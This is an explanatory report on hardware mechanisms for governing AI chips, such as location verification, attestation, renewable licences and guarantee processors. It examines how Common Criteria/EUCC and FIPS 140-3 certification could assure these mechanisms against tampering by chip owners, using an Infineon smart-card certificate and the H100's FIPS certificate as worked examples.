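# Security certification schemes as models for certifying AI chip governance mechanisms

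## AI chip governance mechanisms and how certification works

Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or AI accelerators. A handful of firms design and make nearly all of the advanced ones, and buyers cannot simply copy a chip as they can data or software. This makes chips a convenient way for governments to regulate AI, and the United States already limits which chips its companies may sell to China. Some researchers also want to build controls into the chips themselves. An AI chip governance mechanism is a function in or around the chip that reports or limits what the chip does, for the benefit of someone other than its owner.

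Such a mechanism is of little use if the chip's owner can switch it off undetected. Makers of other security products have faced a similar problem for decades, and they usually address it through certification. An independent laboratory tests the product against written requirements, and an authority reviews the laboratory's work and publishes a certificate. Three certification systems are most relevant here. Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, from smart cards to firewalls. FIPS 140-3 is a standard that the US and Canadian governments apply to hardware and software that performs encryption. The payment industry runs its own evaluations of bank cards and card terminals. It is still unclear whether any of these systems could provide assurance that a governance mechanism in an AI chip would withstand an owner with the money and motive to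 break it, and what a suitable certificate would need if none of them can do so in its current form.

### The proposed mechanisms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by feasibility, from cloud billing records, which already exist, to training runs that start only when several parties have signed, which nobody has prototyped. Four ideas recur among the proposals that need the chip to resist tampering by its owner.

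Location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives t seconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most ct/2 from the landmark, where c is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres. Real signals pass through slower fibre and take indirect routes, so several landmarks repeat the measurement, and their combined results give a region, typically no more precise than a country. The owner can easily delay the replies, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that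 this only makes the estimate less precise, and that a regulator can count an imprecise estimate against the owner.

Location verification is the mechanism closest to wide use. *Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, September 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged that the most feasible way to check locations was a central system of timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up its leads, though it would have significant shortcomings. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, first presented its fleet-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to data centres as an optional service. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity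 and location of their chips for US export-control audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. It depends on a root of trust, the small part of the device that must be sound because everything else relies on it. According to Ansari, the root of trust in NVIDIA's H100 chip is based on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. It can then issue a signed report for another machine to verify.

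Workload attestation also covers what the chip has computed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that attach signed "receipts" to their intermediate results. The receipts can be added up to give the total number of operations that went into a model, and the developer need reveal only that this total fell below an agreed limit. A developer could also prove that a data centre hosted no secret training run, by producing receipts that account for its full capacity. Ansari judges that workload attestation strong enough for governance still needs research and development.

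A renewable operating licence works more like a prepaid meter. The licence provider signs a message that allows one chip to do a set amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops at zero unless a new licence has arrived. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this design blocks the obvious ways to cheat. The signature prevents forgery, a device number inside the licence keeps the owner from loading it onto a second chip, and a serial number that only increases keeps the owner from loading it twice. Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable off switch, since the owner controls the cables and could block any "stop" signal. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its chips.

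The fourth proposal is a general-purpose platform for the other three. In a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a small separate computer called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A protective enclosure holds both. The processor monitors the data and instructions that pass in and out, checks them against a set of rules, and signs statements about compliance without disclosing the data. Depending on its configuration, it can also block work that would break a rule. Authorised parties, which could range from the owner alone to a group of states, can update the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. In *Part II* of the same series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) add that the processor could be simple enough to publish as an open design, which would let outsiders compare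 the design with scans of randomly chosen chips.

### Why the owner's word is not enough

With AI chip governance mechanisms, the user may be the attacker, as O'Gara and colleagues observe. Most chip security instead assumes that the owner and the designer both want to protect the data on the device from someone else. A user who attacks a governance mechanism has physical access to the chip and as much time as the attack takes.

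An owner who reads a chip's private key can load it onto another device in a permitted country, which then answers the landmarks' messages while the real chip runs somewhere else. Petrie and Aarne also describe an attack on the firmware, in which someone installs an altered version and then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature. A chip without defences against this can accept the altered firmware and start normally.

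The party that relies on the mechanism, perhaps an export-control agency or a rival government, sees only signed messages. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the key, but it looks the same whether the key is still inside an intact chip or on a laptop. To trust the message, the relying party therefore needs someone to have already tried to extract the key from a chip of the same design and reported how hard it was.

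Chip designers can supply that knowledge themselves, and at present they mostly do. For Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA designs the chips, provides the monitoring service and runs the attestation service that checks the chips' integrity, so a regulator who relies on the result has to trust NVIDIA at every step. That may be acceptable for catching smugglers, but a foreign government would be hard to persuade. The commercial technology was also designed for a milder threat. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal in this field from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that much of the needed functionality was already on the market. It warned, however, that commercial versions are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

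A company that installs a guarantee processor in front of its most valuable hardware will also want evidence that the device does not leak the company's models or give a foreign government a hidden off switch. Petrie and Aarne therefore include the absence of surveillance and control backdoors in their design requirements, along with security against the owner. An independent examiner would have to look for both backdoors and weaknesses the owner could exploit, and satisfy two parties who may distrust each other.

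### Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

Writers on the subject often say "tamper-proof", which promises more than hardware can usually deliver. Three narrower terms are more useful.

Tamper evidence means a physical attack leaves traces that an inspector can find, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the case. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material. Tamper resistance means a physical attack is difficult and expensive. For example, a designer might place a cryptographic key under layers of circuitry, so that an attacker needs rare equipment and ruins many chips before reaching it. Tamper response means the device detects an attack and responds to it. For example, drilling through a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure wall changes the mesh's electrical properties, and the device then erases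 its keys or disables itself.

Which of these a mechanism needs depends on what the relying party wants from it. Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is sufficient for a record of past use, because an owner could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. That depends on whether inspectors visit and how many chips the owner has to alter. If an owner has tampered with 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre, an inspector who examines 60 at random, and always recognises the traces, has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the owner has tampered with one chip in a thousand, the chance is about 6 per cent. Tamper evidence therefore works well against a false account of a very large training run, for which the owner may need to corrupt many chips. It works less well for schemes that cap the size of a cluster, where O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices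 could connect groups of chips that are supposed to be separate.

A promise about future use is harder to secure. If a state promises not to train any model above a certain size next year and then changes its mind, the other side can learn from a broken seal that the agreement is over, but the chips keep working. The device therefore has to respond to tampering by itself. Erasing a compromised chip's keys stops it from signing false statements, but it may still compute. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker can bypass the controls. They discuss capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, microscopic one-way switches that scramble its circuits, and a thin layer of reactive material that burns it.

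These protections have drawbacks. The sensors need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could disable them by unplugging the machine. The enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip. A false alarm destroys working hardware, which matters in a cluster of many thousands of chips. Partly for these reasons, the literature tends to favour tamper evidence as the first goal. CNAS proposed tamper-evident chips as an early stage where inspections are possible, with stronger protection to follow. Ansari argues that tamper-evident assurance, modelled on nuclear inspections, is the right standard and not only a first step. That argument is persuasive for agreements that admit inspectors, but tamper evidence is of little use to an exporter whose chips have disappeared into a country that doesn't allow inspections.

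### How a product gets its certificate

O'Gara et al. and Petrie and Aarne both point to FIPS 140 as a model for checking these protections. FIPS 140 differs from Common Criteria and the payment schemes in many details, but products go through much the same stages in all of them.

First, a body such as a government agency, an industry group or a committee of specialists writes the requirements that every product of a certain type must meet. A vendor who wants a certificate then writes a claim about its own product, stating which version it is submitting, what the product protects, and under what conditions. The certification scheme is the set of rules for this process and the authority behind them.

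The vendor next hires an evaluation laboratory, usually a commercial firm that an accreditation body has checked for competence. The laboratory receives samples, design documents, and often source code. Its staff check the documents against the product, run tests, and attack the product if the scheme requires it. If they find a fault, the vendor can normally fix it and resubmit, or quietly withdraw, so failures seldom become public.

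The laboratory sends its report to the authority, which is a government agency for Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, and an industry body for payments. Reviewers there read the report and question the laboratory about it, but do not usually repeat the tests. If they are satisfied, the authority issues the certificate and adds the product to a public list.

Most of the money goes from the vendor to the laboratory under an ordinary commercial contract. Some authorities also charge the vendor a fee, while others are publicly funded. Buyers who rely on the certificate pay for it indirectly, through the price of the product. Because the vendor pays the laboratory and can choose among competitors, the laboratory may be too lenient. The main check on this is the authority's review, backed by its power to stop accepting a laboratory's work.

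A certificate needs upkeep because it describes the version the laboratory tested, and vendors often change their products. For a small change, the vendor may only have to explain why security is unaffected, but a larger change requires new testing. Certificates can also expire on a set date, and the authority may withdraw one early if a serious flaw is found. Devices keep working after their certificate is withdrawn, so anyone who depends on them has to keep checking the certificate list.

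### What a certificate can answer

With a certified product, it is safer to ask separately whether anyone examined that product, whether it meets its stated claim, and whether the claim is the right one. People tend instead to read the certificate as a statement that the product is secure.

The first is a matter of record but is easy to get wrong. If the laboratory examined a chip with one version of its firmware and the data centre runs the next version, the examination may not cover the chips in use. The grades on some certificates mostly belong here too, since a Common Criteria assurance level describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product.

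The certificate records the laboratory's finding on whether the product meets its claim. Testers work for a set time with certain skills and equipment, so a pass means that they found no way to defeat the product's security under those conditions. This is evidence that the product is secure, but it is weaker than proof that no such way exists.

A laboratory tests whether a product meets its security claim, but it mostly doesn't judge whether that claim is the right one. For example, the confidential computing feature on NVIDIA's chips keeps a customer's data hidden from others with access to the machine, but Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim it was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. A laboratory could correctly find that the feature meets NVIDIA's claim, but an export-control agency would be mistaken to conclude from the certificate that a chip's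 owner cannot extract the attestation key.

The same mismatch can arise even when nobody has compromised the hardware. A chip may truthfully report that it is in a permitted country while a customer in a prohibited one rents it over the internet, which is why the US government has separate rules on remote access. Testing the chip more rigorously would not reveal either problem. The party that will rely on the certificate has to specify what protection it needs, and against whom, before the vendor writes its claim.

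## Reading a Common Criteria certificate

On 27 April 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a security chip that Infineon makes for smart cards. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) is a useful certificate to study because people who attack smart cards often have the card in their hands, as the owner of an AI chip does. BSI issued it under EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria scheme. Its main entries are:

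| Line | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Infineon Smartcard IC IFX_CCI_000011h, 00001Bh, 00001Eh, 000025h, G12 | The exact chip and revision |
| Laboratory | TÜV Informationstechnik, Essen | The firm that tested it |
| Assurance level | EUCC High with AVA_VAN.5 | How strong an attacker the chip withstood |
| Assurance package | EAL 5 with ten additions; EAL 6 for a "sub-TSF" | How thoroughly the laboratory examined it |
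| Protection profile | Security IC Platform, 2014 | The standard requirements for this class of chip |
| Recognition | Up to EAL 2 | How much of the result other countries have agreed to accept |
| Valid until | 26 April 2031 | Five years from issue |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which created EUCC, requires the certificate number to consist of the scheme's name, a reference for the certification body, the year and month of issue, and a serial number. BSI limits the certificate to this version of the chip in its evaluated configuration and states that it is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. Anyone who relies on the certificate also needs the 32-page certification report that BSI publishes with it.

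### What Infineon submitted

The line naming the product identifies the target of evaluation, the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate covers. G12 is the silicon revision. The four identifiers belong to one physical design, which Infineon can sell with different amounts of memory or with some functions blocked. In BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), the target also includes two permitted firmware versions and several optional software libraries, each with its version number. Infineon also delivers thirteen manuals, and BSI's verdict holds only for customers who follow them.

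A certificate can cover only part of a product. Infineon ships one firmware component and one library that are not part of the chip's certified security functions. RSA encryption (a common public-key method) is in scope only for keys of up to 2,112 bits, although the RSA library handles keys twice as long. The card's operating system and applications are entirely outside the target of evaluation.

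Infineon also wrote the security target, which is the claim that the laboratory tested. It describes the threats to the chip, the conditions in which customers will use it, and the requirements it has to meet. The full text is confidential, and the public gets a "lite" version. Infineon's *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11/R11/M11 Security Target Lite* (2025), which covers another of its chips, lists its intended audience as evaluators, certifiers, and developers of products that use the chip. An export-control agency that wanted to rely on such a chip would need a specialist to read the security target.

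Common Criteria lists functional requirements and assurance requirements in separate catalogues. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, such as encrypt data or generate random numbers. Assurance requirements describe what the developer must give the laboratory, and what the laboratory must do with it. For an AI chip, "sign each location reply with a key that never leaves the chip" would be a functional requirement, and "give the evaluators the source code" would be an assurance requirement.

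Each requirement has a code. The open database sec-certs, which extracts data from certificates, lists the codes in Infineon's security target. One of them, FPT_PHP.3, requires the chip to resist physical tampering and respond to it automatically. The same family contains FPT_PHP.1, which requires that an inspector be able to tell that someone has tampered with the device, and FPT_PHP.2, which requires that the device also notify someone. An AI chip designer who wants only tamper evidence could therefore claim FPT_PHP.1 without FPT_PHP.3. The codes don't measure how well a product meets a requirement, so a reader has to check the assurance entries for that.

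### The seven assurance levels

Common Criteria bundles assurance requirements into seven packages, called evaluation assurance levels. Each includes the demands of the level below and adds more.

| Level | What the evaluator also sees | What the evaluator also does | Attack testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product, its manuals and a basic description of its interfaces | Tests some functions and tries published weaknesses | AVA_VAN.1 |
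| EAL2 | An outline of the design and the developer's test results | Repeats some of those tests and looks for new weaknesses | AVA_VAN.2 |
| EAL3 | A fuller design and the security rules of the development site | Checks how the developer protects the site and controls changes | AVA_VAN.2 |
| EAL4 | The design of individual modules, plus source code or chip design files | Compares a sample of the code with the design | AVA_VAN.3 |
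| EAL5 | A design in structured notation and tests of every module | Checks that the internal structure is orderly | AVA_VAN.4 |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security policy and a complete map from code to design | Checks the model and the whole map | AVA_VAN.5 |
| EAL7 | Mathematical specifications of the interfaces and design, with proofs that they agree | Checks the proofs and reruns every developer test | AVA_VAN.5 |

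The Common Criteria standard treats EAL4 as roughly the highest level that a vendor can afford to apply to an existing product line. Higher levels usually require designers to have planned for the evaluation from the start, which is a problem for AI chips already on sale.

Vendors can also add individual requirements to a package, which is called augmentation and often marked with a plus sign. Infineon's chip has EAL5 with ten additions. Nine come from EAL6, and the tenth, ALC_FLR.3, covers procedures for fixing flaws and belongs to no level. The chip as a whole lacks only one EAL6 requirement, the mathematical model of its security policy. The certificate grants EAL6 to a "sub-TSF", meaning some of the chip's security functions, and readers must check the security target to find out which ones.

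A chip's certified assurance level can change even if the hardware stays the same. BSI certified the same G12 revision at EAL6 augmented in 2018, according to sec-certs. Both certificates include attack testing at AVA_VAN.5, so the lower level in 2026 doesn't show that the chip got worse. The 2026 evaluation used a newer edition of Common Criteria that allows different levels for different parts of a product, which probably explains the change. More certificates are likely to have split levels, since Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), a notice from the smart-card industry's association, presents a successor to the chip's protection profile along with a family of ready-made "multi-assurance" configurations.

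A more serious mistake is to rely on a high assurance level without checking how narrow the target is. Suppose the maker of an AI chip submits only the routine that checks firmware signatures when the chip starts. A laboratory could examine that routine at EAL6 and find nothing wrong. The target would exclude the counter that records use, the connections to neighbouring chips and the circuit that enforces a limit, so an owner could defeat any of them without making the certificate false. An EAL4 certificate that covered all of them would be more useful to a regulator.

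The European standards organization CEN-CENELEC warned manufacturers about the same gap in *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a webinar on the EU's new cybersecurity law for digital products. The target of evaluation may be only a subset of the product that the law covers, in which case manufacturers have to close the gap with a new or updated security target or protection profile. Readers of an EUCC certificate can at least see the gap, because the certificate or its report must state whether the body certified the whole product or only parts of it.

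### How strong an attacker the chip withstood

For a governance mechanism, the AVA_VAN entry is more informative than the EAL. It gives the depth of the vulnerability analysis on a scale from 1 to 5, and a vendor can raise it without raising the rest of the package. For example, EU rules for digital identity wallets refer to an EAL4 evaluation combined with vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5.

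At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. At AVA_VAN.2, they also analyse the design themselves to look for other weaknesses, and from AVA_VAN.3 they have the source code or chip design files. At each further level, the search becomes more systematic and the evaluators imitate a more capable attacker.

Common Criteria measures an attacker's capability as attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack needs. European certification bodies and the smart card industry developed a version of the method for smart cards, published as the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapted it for EUCC under the same title (2025). The point values here come from the ENISA document, a February 2025 draft of version 2. ENISA has listed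 the final version 2 as the applicable one since December 2025.

An attack's score decides which levels the product can still reach:

| Score of the attack | The product resists attackers with this potential | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

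A high score is good for the vendor, because it means the attack is hard. The easiest successful attack determines the result. A chip with one attack at 27 points fails AVA_VAN.5 even if every other known attack scores 40.

### Scoring an attack

The general Common Criteria method gives each factor a single score. The smart-card method scores the attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card, and the laboratory adds the two scores. ENISA assumes that the person who finds the attack writes complete instructions and someone else follows them, as might happen if a script appeared on the internet.

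| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour: 0/0. Under a day: 1/3. Under a week: 2/4. Under a month: 3/6. Over a month: 5/8. Over four months: 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0/0. Proficient: 2/2. Expert: 5/4. Experts in several fields: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0/0. Restricted: 2/2. Sensitive: 4/3. Critical: 6/5. Known to a few individuals: 9/not practical |
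| Access to samples | Under 10: 0/0. Under 30: 1/2. Under 100: 2/4. Over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | None: 0/0. Standard: 1/2. Specialised: 3/4. Bespoke: 5/6. Several bespoke tools: 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed: 0. Restricted: 2. Sensitive: 5. Critical: 9. These count for finding only |

"Restricted" knowledge means documents that customers receive under a non-disclosure agreement, while "critical" knowledge is information that only a few teams inside the company have. ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price. A tool that costs up to €10,000 is standard, one between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke.

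Open samples are chips that the vendor unlocks for the laboratory, for example so that evaluators can run test software without the usual protections. They save time, but a real attacker would have to steal one or attack without one. The laboratory therefore calculates the score with and without open samples and normally takes the lower result. If the attack would be impractical without open samples, the vendor can have the score based on them set aside, provided that the samples are not publicly available and the vendor formally confirms that users cannot reach the same function on chips in the field.

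In a hypothetical example, a smart-card chip encrypts data with a secret key unique to that chip. An attacker fires a laser at the chip during encryption, compares the faulty results with correct ones, and works out the key.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks | 5 | Four days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert, because each chip needs delicate preparation | 4 |
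| Knowledge | Manuals under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Samples | Eight chips | 0 | One chip | 0 |
| Equipment | Laser workstation (specialised) | 3 | The same | 4 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| Total | | 15 | | 12 |

The sum is 27, so the chip resists attackers of moderate potential. It could pass AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

The vendor now adds a protective layer that the attacker can get through only with a high-end focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires circuits on a chip. The equipment rating changes from specialised to bespoke, which raises its points from 3 to 5 for finding the attack and from 4 to 6 for repeating it. With the other factors unchanged, the total becomes 31 and the chip passes AVA_VAN.5.

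The chip scores 31, the minimum needed to pass. If someone posts the restricted manuals online, the score drops back to 29. If a refurbished ion-beam machine of the required quality becomes available for less than €200,000, the score can fall to 27. The score can therefore drop without any change to the chip, which is one reason BSI wants certificate holders to have their products reassessed as attack methods improve.

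Whether chips share a key matters even more. If every chip held the same master key, the first attacker could publish it, and ENISA's method would normally allow no points for repeating the attack. The original laser attack would then score only 15, too low for the chip to meet any AVA_VAN level. A unique key in each AI chip therefore not only identifies the chip but also means that an owner who extracts one key has to repeat the work on the next chip.

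The scores also involve judgement. Evaluators rarely attack a product for more than three months, so they often have to estimate how long a complete attack would take. The vendor can dispute their estimates, and if the two can't agree, the certification body decides. Some attacks count as "not practical", which gives the product a high rating whatever the other factors are. One test is how many samples of the product the attacker needs. If the vendor plans to build 20,000 units, finding an attack counts as not practical if it takes at least 1,025 samples, and repeating it does if it takes at least 248. These thresholds make sense for an attacker who has to collect bank cards, but a data-centre operator may already own thousands of identical AI chips.

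For the real Infineon chip, BSI reports that "no attack scenario with the attack potential high was actually successful." The laboratory's full evaluation report is confidential, so the public knows that the chip passed but not which attack came closest or how many points that attack scored. The factors can add up to more than 70 points, but the top grade begins at 31 and has no subdivisions. A chip that barely resists a well-equipped criminal group can therefore receive the same AVA_VAN.5 rating as one that might hold out against a state laboratory.

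The smart-card method may also fit other chips badly. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, notes that connected devices face remote attacks more than physical ones, and that their makers can often patch them, which is hard to do with a smart card. It adds that when a device has its own unique key, a single successful attack is tolerable but one that scales to many devices is catastrophic, and that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts. Points from the smart-card method and the general method are also not interchangeable, since the general method allows up to 19 points for elapsed time alone.

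### Building on a certified chip

A smart-card chip isn't useful until someone adds an operating system and an application. Many card makers use the same chip, and composite evaluation lets them reuse the chip's certificate instead of having their laboratories examine the chip again.

The laboratory that evaluated the chip writes a confidential report of the results that matter to the laboratory evaluating the finished card. EUCC requires the first laboratory to share the relevant information. The chip's manuals list the protective measures that the software has to provide, and the card maker writes its software to include them. The card maker's laboratory then checks that those measures are present and effective, and attacks the software and chip together, but it does not repeat the evaluation of the chip. ENISA estimates that attack testing takes one to three person-months for a composite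 product at AVA_VAN.5, compared with about three for a new chip.

A chip certificate alone reveals little about the finished product. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes an attack on a cryptocurrency wallet card with an EAL6+ chip. The researchers, who work for a rival wallet maker, used a laser to disrupt a single check in Tangem's firmware, which let them set the card's password to any value they chose. They also had to evade the chip's own fault detection. Their equipment cost about $250,000, and the cards' firmware cannot be updated. A composite evaluation is supposed to look for this kind of weakness by testing whether the software protects against attacks that the chip is not guaranteed to stop.

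An AI chip maker could use the same approach by building a guarantee processor around a certified security chip. The certificate would support the claim that the signing key is hard to extract, but not that the AI chip sends the processor a true count of its operations. If the owner altered the count on its way to the security chip, the chip would still produce a valid signature for the false count. The composite evaluation would therefore have to cover the circuit that counts operations and the path from it to the security chip.

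The underlying certificate also ages. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, when others build on the results. The second laboratory has to check BSI's list for updates, because the original report may no longer describe the best attacks.

### Attacks that fall outside the claim

A laboratory tests a product in the environment that the security target describes. The product can still pass if an attack works only when the actual environment doesn't match that description.

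Infineon's security target contains several such conditions. The developer of the card's software must handle keys properly, and the card maker must protect the chip until it reaches the consumer. Customers who order chips with their software already installed and the loading function switched off must also arrange secure delivery or build protection into the software. BSI warns that these chips do not fully protect themselves in transit, so a thief who intercepts a shipment and exploits this weakness has not broken a certified security claim.

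BSI also did not rate the strength of the chip's encryption algorithms. It tells users to check whether anything with a security level below 120 bits suits their purpose. This includes the old Triple-DES cipher, which the chip still offers, and RSA keys shorter than 2,800 bits. BSI did not assess the cryptographic strength of the function that loads new software either, although the laboratory found no flaws in Infineon's implementation.

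These conditions are reasonable for a component that other companies build into their products. A similar assumption could make an AI chip's certificate useless for governance. Vendors of data-centre equipment often assume a locked building and trustworthy administrators, but an owner who wants to defeat a governance mechanism employs those administrators. If the security target assumes they are trustworthy, the evaluation excludes their attacks, and the chip could achieve AVA_VAN.5 without any defence against them. A regulator should therefore check the assumptions in the security target before considering the grades.

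### What EUCC changed

BSI and its counterparts in other European countries used to issue Common Criteria certificates under national rules. EUCC gives them common rules and adds an EU assurance level to each certificate. The level depends on AVA_VAN, not the EAL. AVA_VAN.1 and 2 count as "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 all count as "high". The "high" level covers a wide range, since a product can earn it when the easiest attack scores 21 points, while Infineon's chip needed 31. The figure to look for is the AVA_VAN number, which the EU label on a product must also show.

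EUCC limits certificates to five years unless the national authority approves longer. Germany's BSI had already given a related Infineon chip a five-year certificate in 2018, according to sec-certs. Vendors often seek a new certificate much sooner. The 2026 certificate is the seventh for its chip since 2018, and the recent changes were mainly to software libraries and manuals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the EUCC rules on certifying series of products and on keeping a certificate current as its product changes.

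Certificate holders also have duties under EUCC after the evaluation ends. Infineon may sell chips under the certificate only if they are strictly identical to the certified product. It must watch for vulnerabilities, report relevant ones to BSI, and publish how long it will provide support. BSI can suspend the certificate while Infineon fixes a problem.

For AI chips, the most important rule may be the restriction on AVA_VAN.4 and 5. A certification body can normally issue these levels only if the product belongs to a technical domain with agreed evaluation methods, or to a category with a listed protection profile at that level. EUCC has two technical domains, one for smart cards and similar devices and one for hardware with a protective enclosure, such as payment terminals. A sealed guarantee processor might fit into the second domain, but an ordinary AI accelerator doesn't fit well into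 either. Its maker would need a new domain or listed profile, or would have to convince the national authority that neither was likely in the foreseeable future and that its case justified an exception.

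## Reading a FIPS 140-3 certificate

EUCC has no ready category for an AI accelerator, but the US and Canadian governments have already certified one. NVIDIA's H100 holds FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446 at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement from Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the process. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from the laboratory atsec, dates number 5445 to 28 July 2026, so NVIDIA probably received its certificate at about the same time. The certificate is good evidence that the H100's encryption works correctly. It is much weaker evidence about whether an owner could extract the chip's attestation key, because FIPS 140-3 mostly checks that a device has certain protections and does not measure how hard they are to defeat.

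### Who checks what

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which issues the certificates. Ezurio's *FIPS Cryptographic Modules* explains that the security requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and the test methods from its companion, ISO/IEC 24759. US federal agencies need validated products to encrypt sensitive data, so many vendors seek a certificate to sell to them.

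Accredited laboratories test products, and government staff at the CMVP review their reports. While a product is still at the laboratory, it can appear on NIST's list of implementations under test (*IUT List*, 2026). NIST describes this list as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the products on it, so a vendor can truthfully say that NIST lists its product even though nobody in government has looked at it. Once the laboratory submits its report, the product moves to a list of modules in process, which had 181 entries on 30 November (NIST, 2026).

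The certificate is short. Mobile-ID's *NIST CMVP Validation Record*, a vendor's summary of its own Level 3 certificate, lists the part number, the firmware version, the laboratory, a validation date of 16 June 2026 and a sunset date of 27 January 2031. The vendor must also publish a security policy, which describes the product and how to operate it. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) is 73 pages long.

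A security policy serves some of the same purposes as a Common Criteria security target, but the vendor has less freedom in writing it. FIPS 140-3 fixes the requirements for each level, so a vendor cannot exclude an inconvenient attack by assuming that administrators are trustworthy. The vendor also cannot add a requirement that the standard lacks. A regulator could write "count every operation accurately" into a Common Criteria protection profile, but FIPS 140-3 provides no way to add such a requirement.

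### What lies inside the boundary

A FIPS certificate covers a cryptographic module, meaning the hardware, firmware or software inside a boundary that the vendor defines. The module may be smaller than the product. Thales TCT, which sells encryption hardware to the US government, gives the example of a server in which only an internal card is validated. The boundary can also enclose part of a single chip. NIST's list of modules in process includes "crypto sub-chips" from Samsung and the memory maker KIOXIA. These sub-chips are blocks inside larger storage controllers.

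An AI chipmaker could likewise submit only the chip's security processor, and the certificate might still carry the name of the whole chip. Vendors can also exclude components physically inside the boundary if they justify the exclusion. For instance, sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, an entry for a sealed server made by Private Machines, refers readers to the security policy for a list of excluded components.

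Even if the boundary enclosed the whole chip, a laboratory would not test every function. The requirements concern keys, algorithms, access to the module and the module's protection. The laboratory would check that the chip signs a usage record correctly but would have no reason to check that the record is true.

A certificate may also cover a module only when the operator configures it in a certain way. NIST's *Certificate #4553* covers an IBM encryption card only "when operated in FIPS mode". That condition is reasonable for a bank that wants to protect its own keys. But the owner of an AI chip might prefer another mode, so the chip's attestation would need to include its current mode.

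### The four levels

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. The physical requirements for hardware matter most when the owner may be the attacker:

| Level | What the hardware must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective coating |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and seals, a coating or an enclosure that shows traces of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, no openings that admit a probe, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover or door. The module must also protect itself at abnormal voltages and temperatures or pass tests under those conditions |
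| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, active protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures, and defences against deliberately induced faults |

Level 2 requires tamper evidence, on the assumption that the owner wants to detect tampering. With many Level 2 products, the customer applies the seals, inspects them and keeps the spares. This works well for a company worried about intruders, but under the same arrangement a data-centre operator who opened an AI chip could put a fresh seal on it. An agency relying on tamper evidence would need seals that the operator cannot replace, and its own inspectors to check them.

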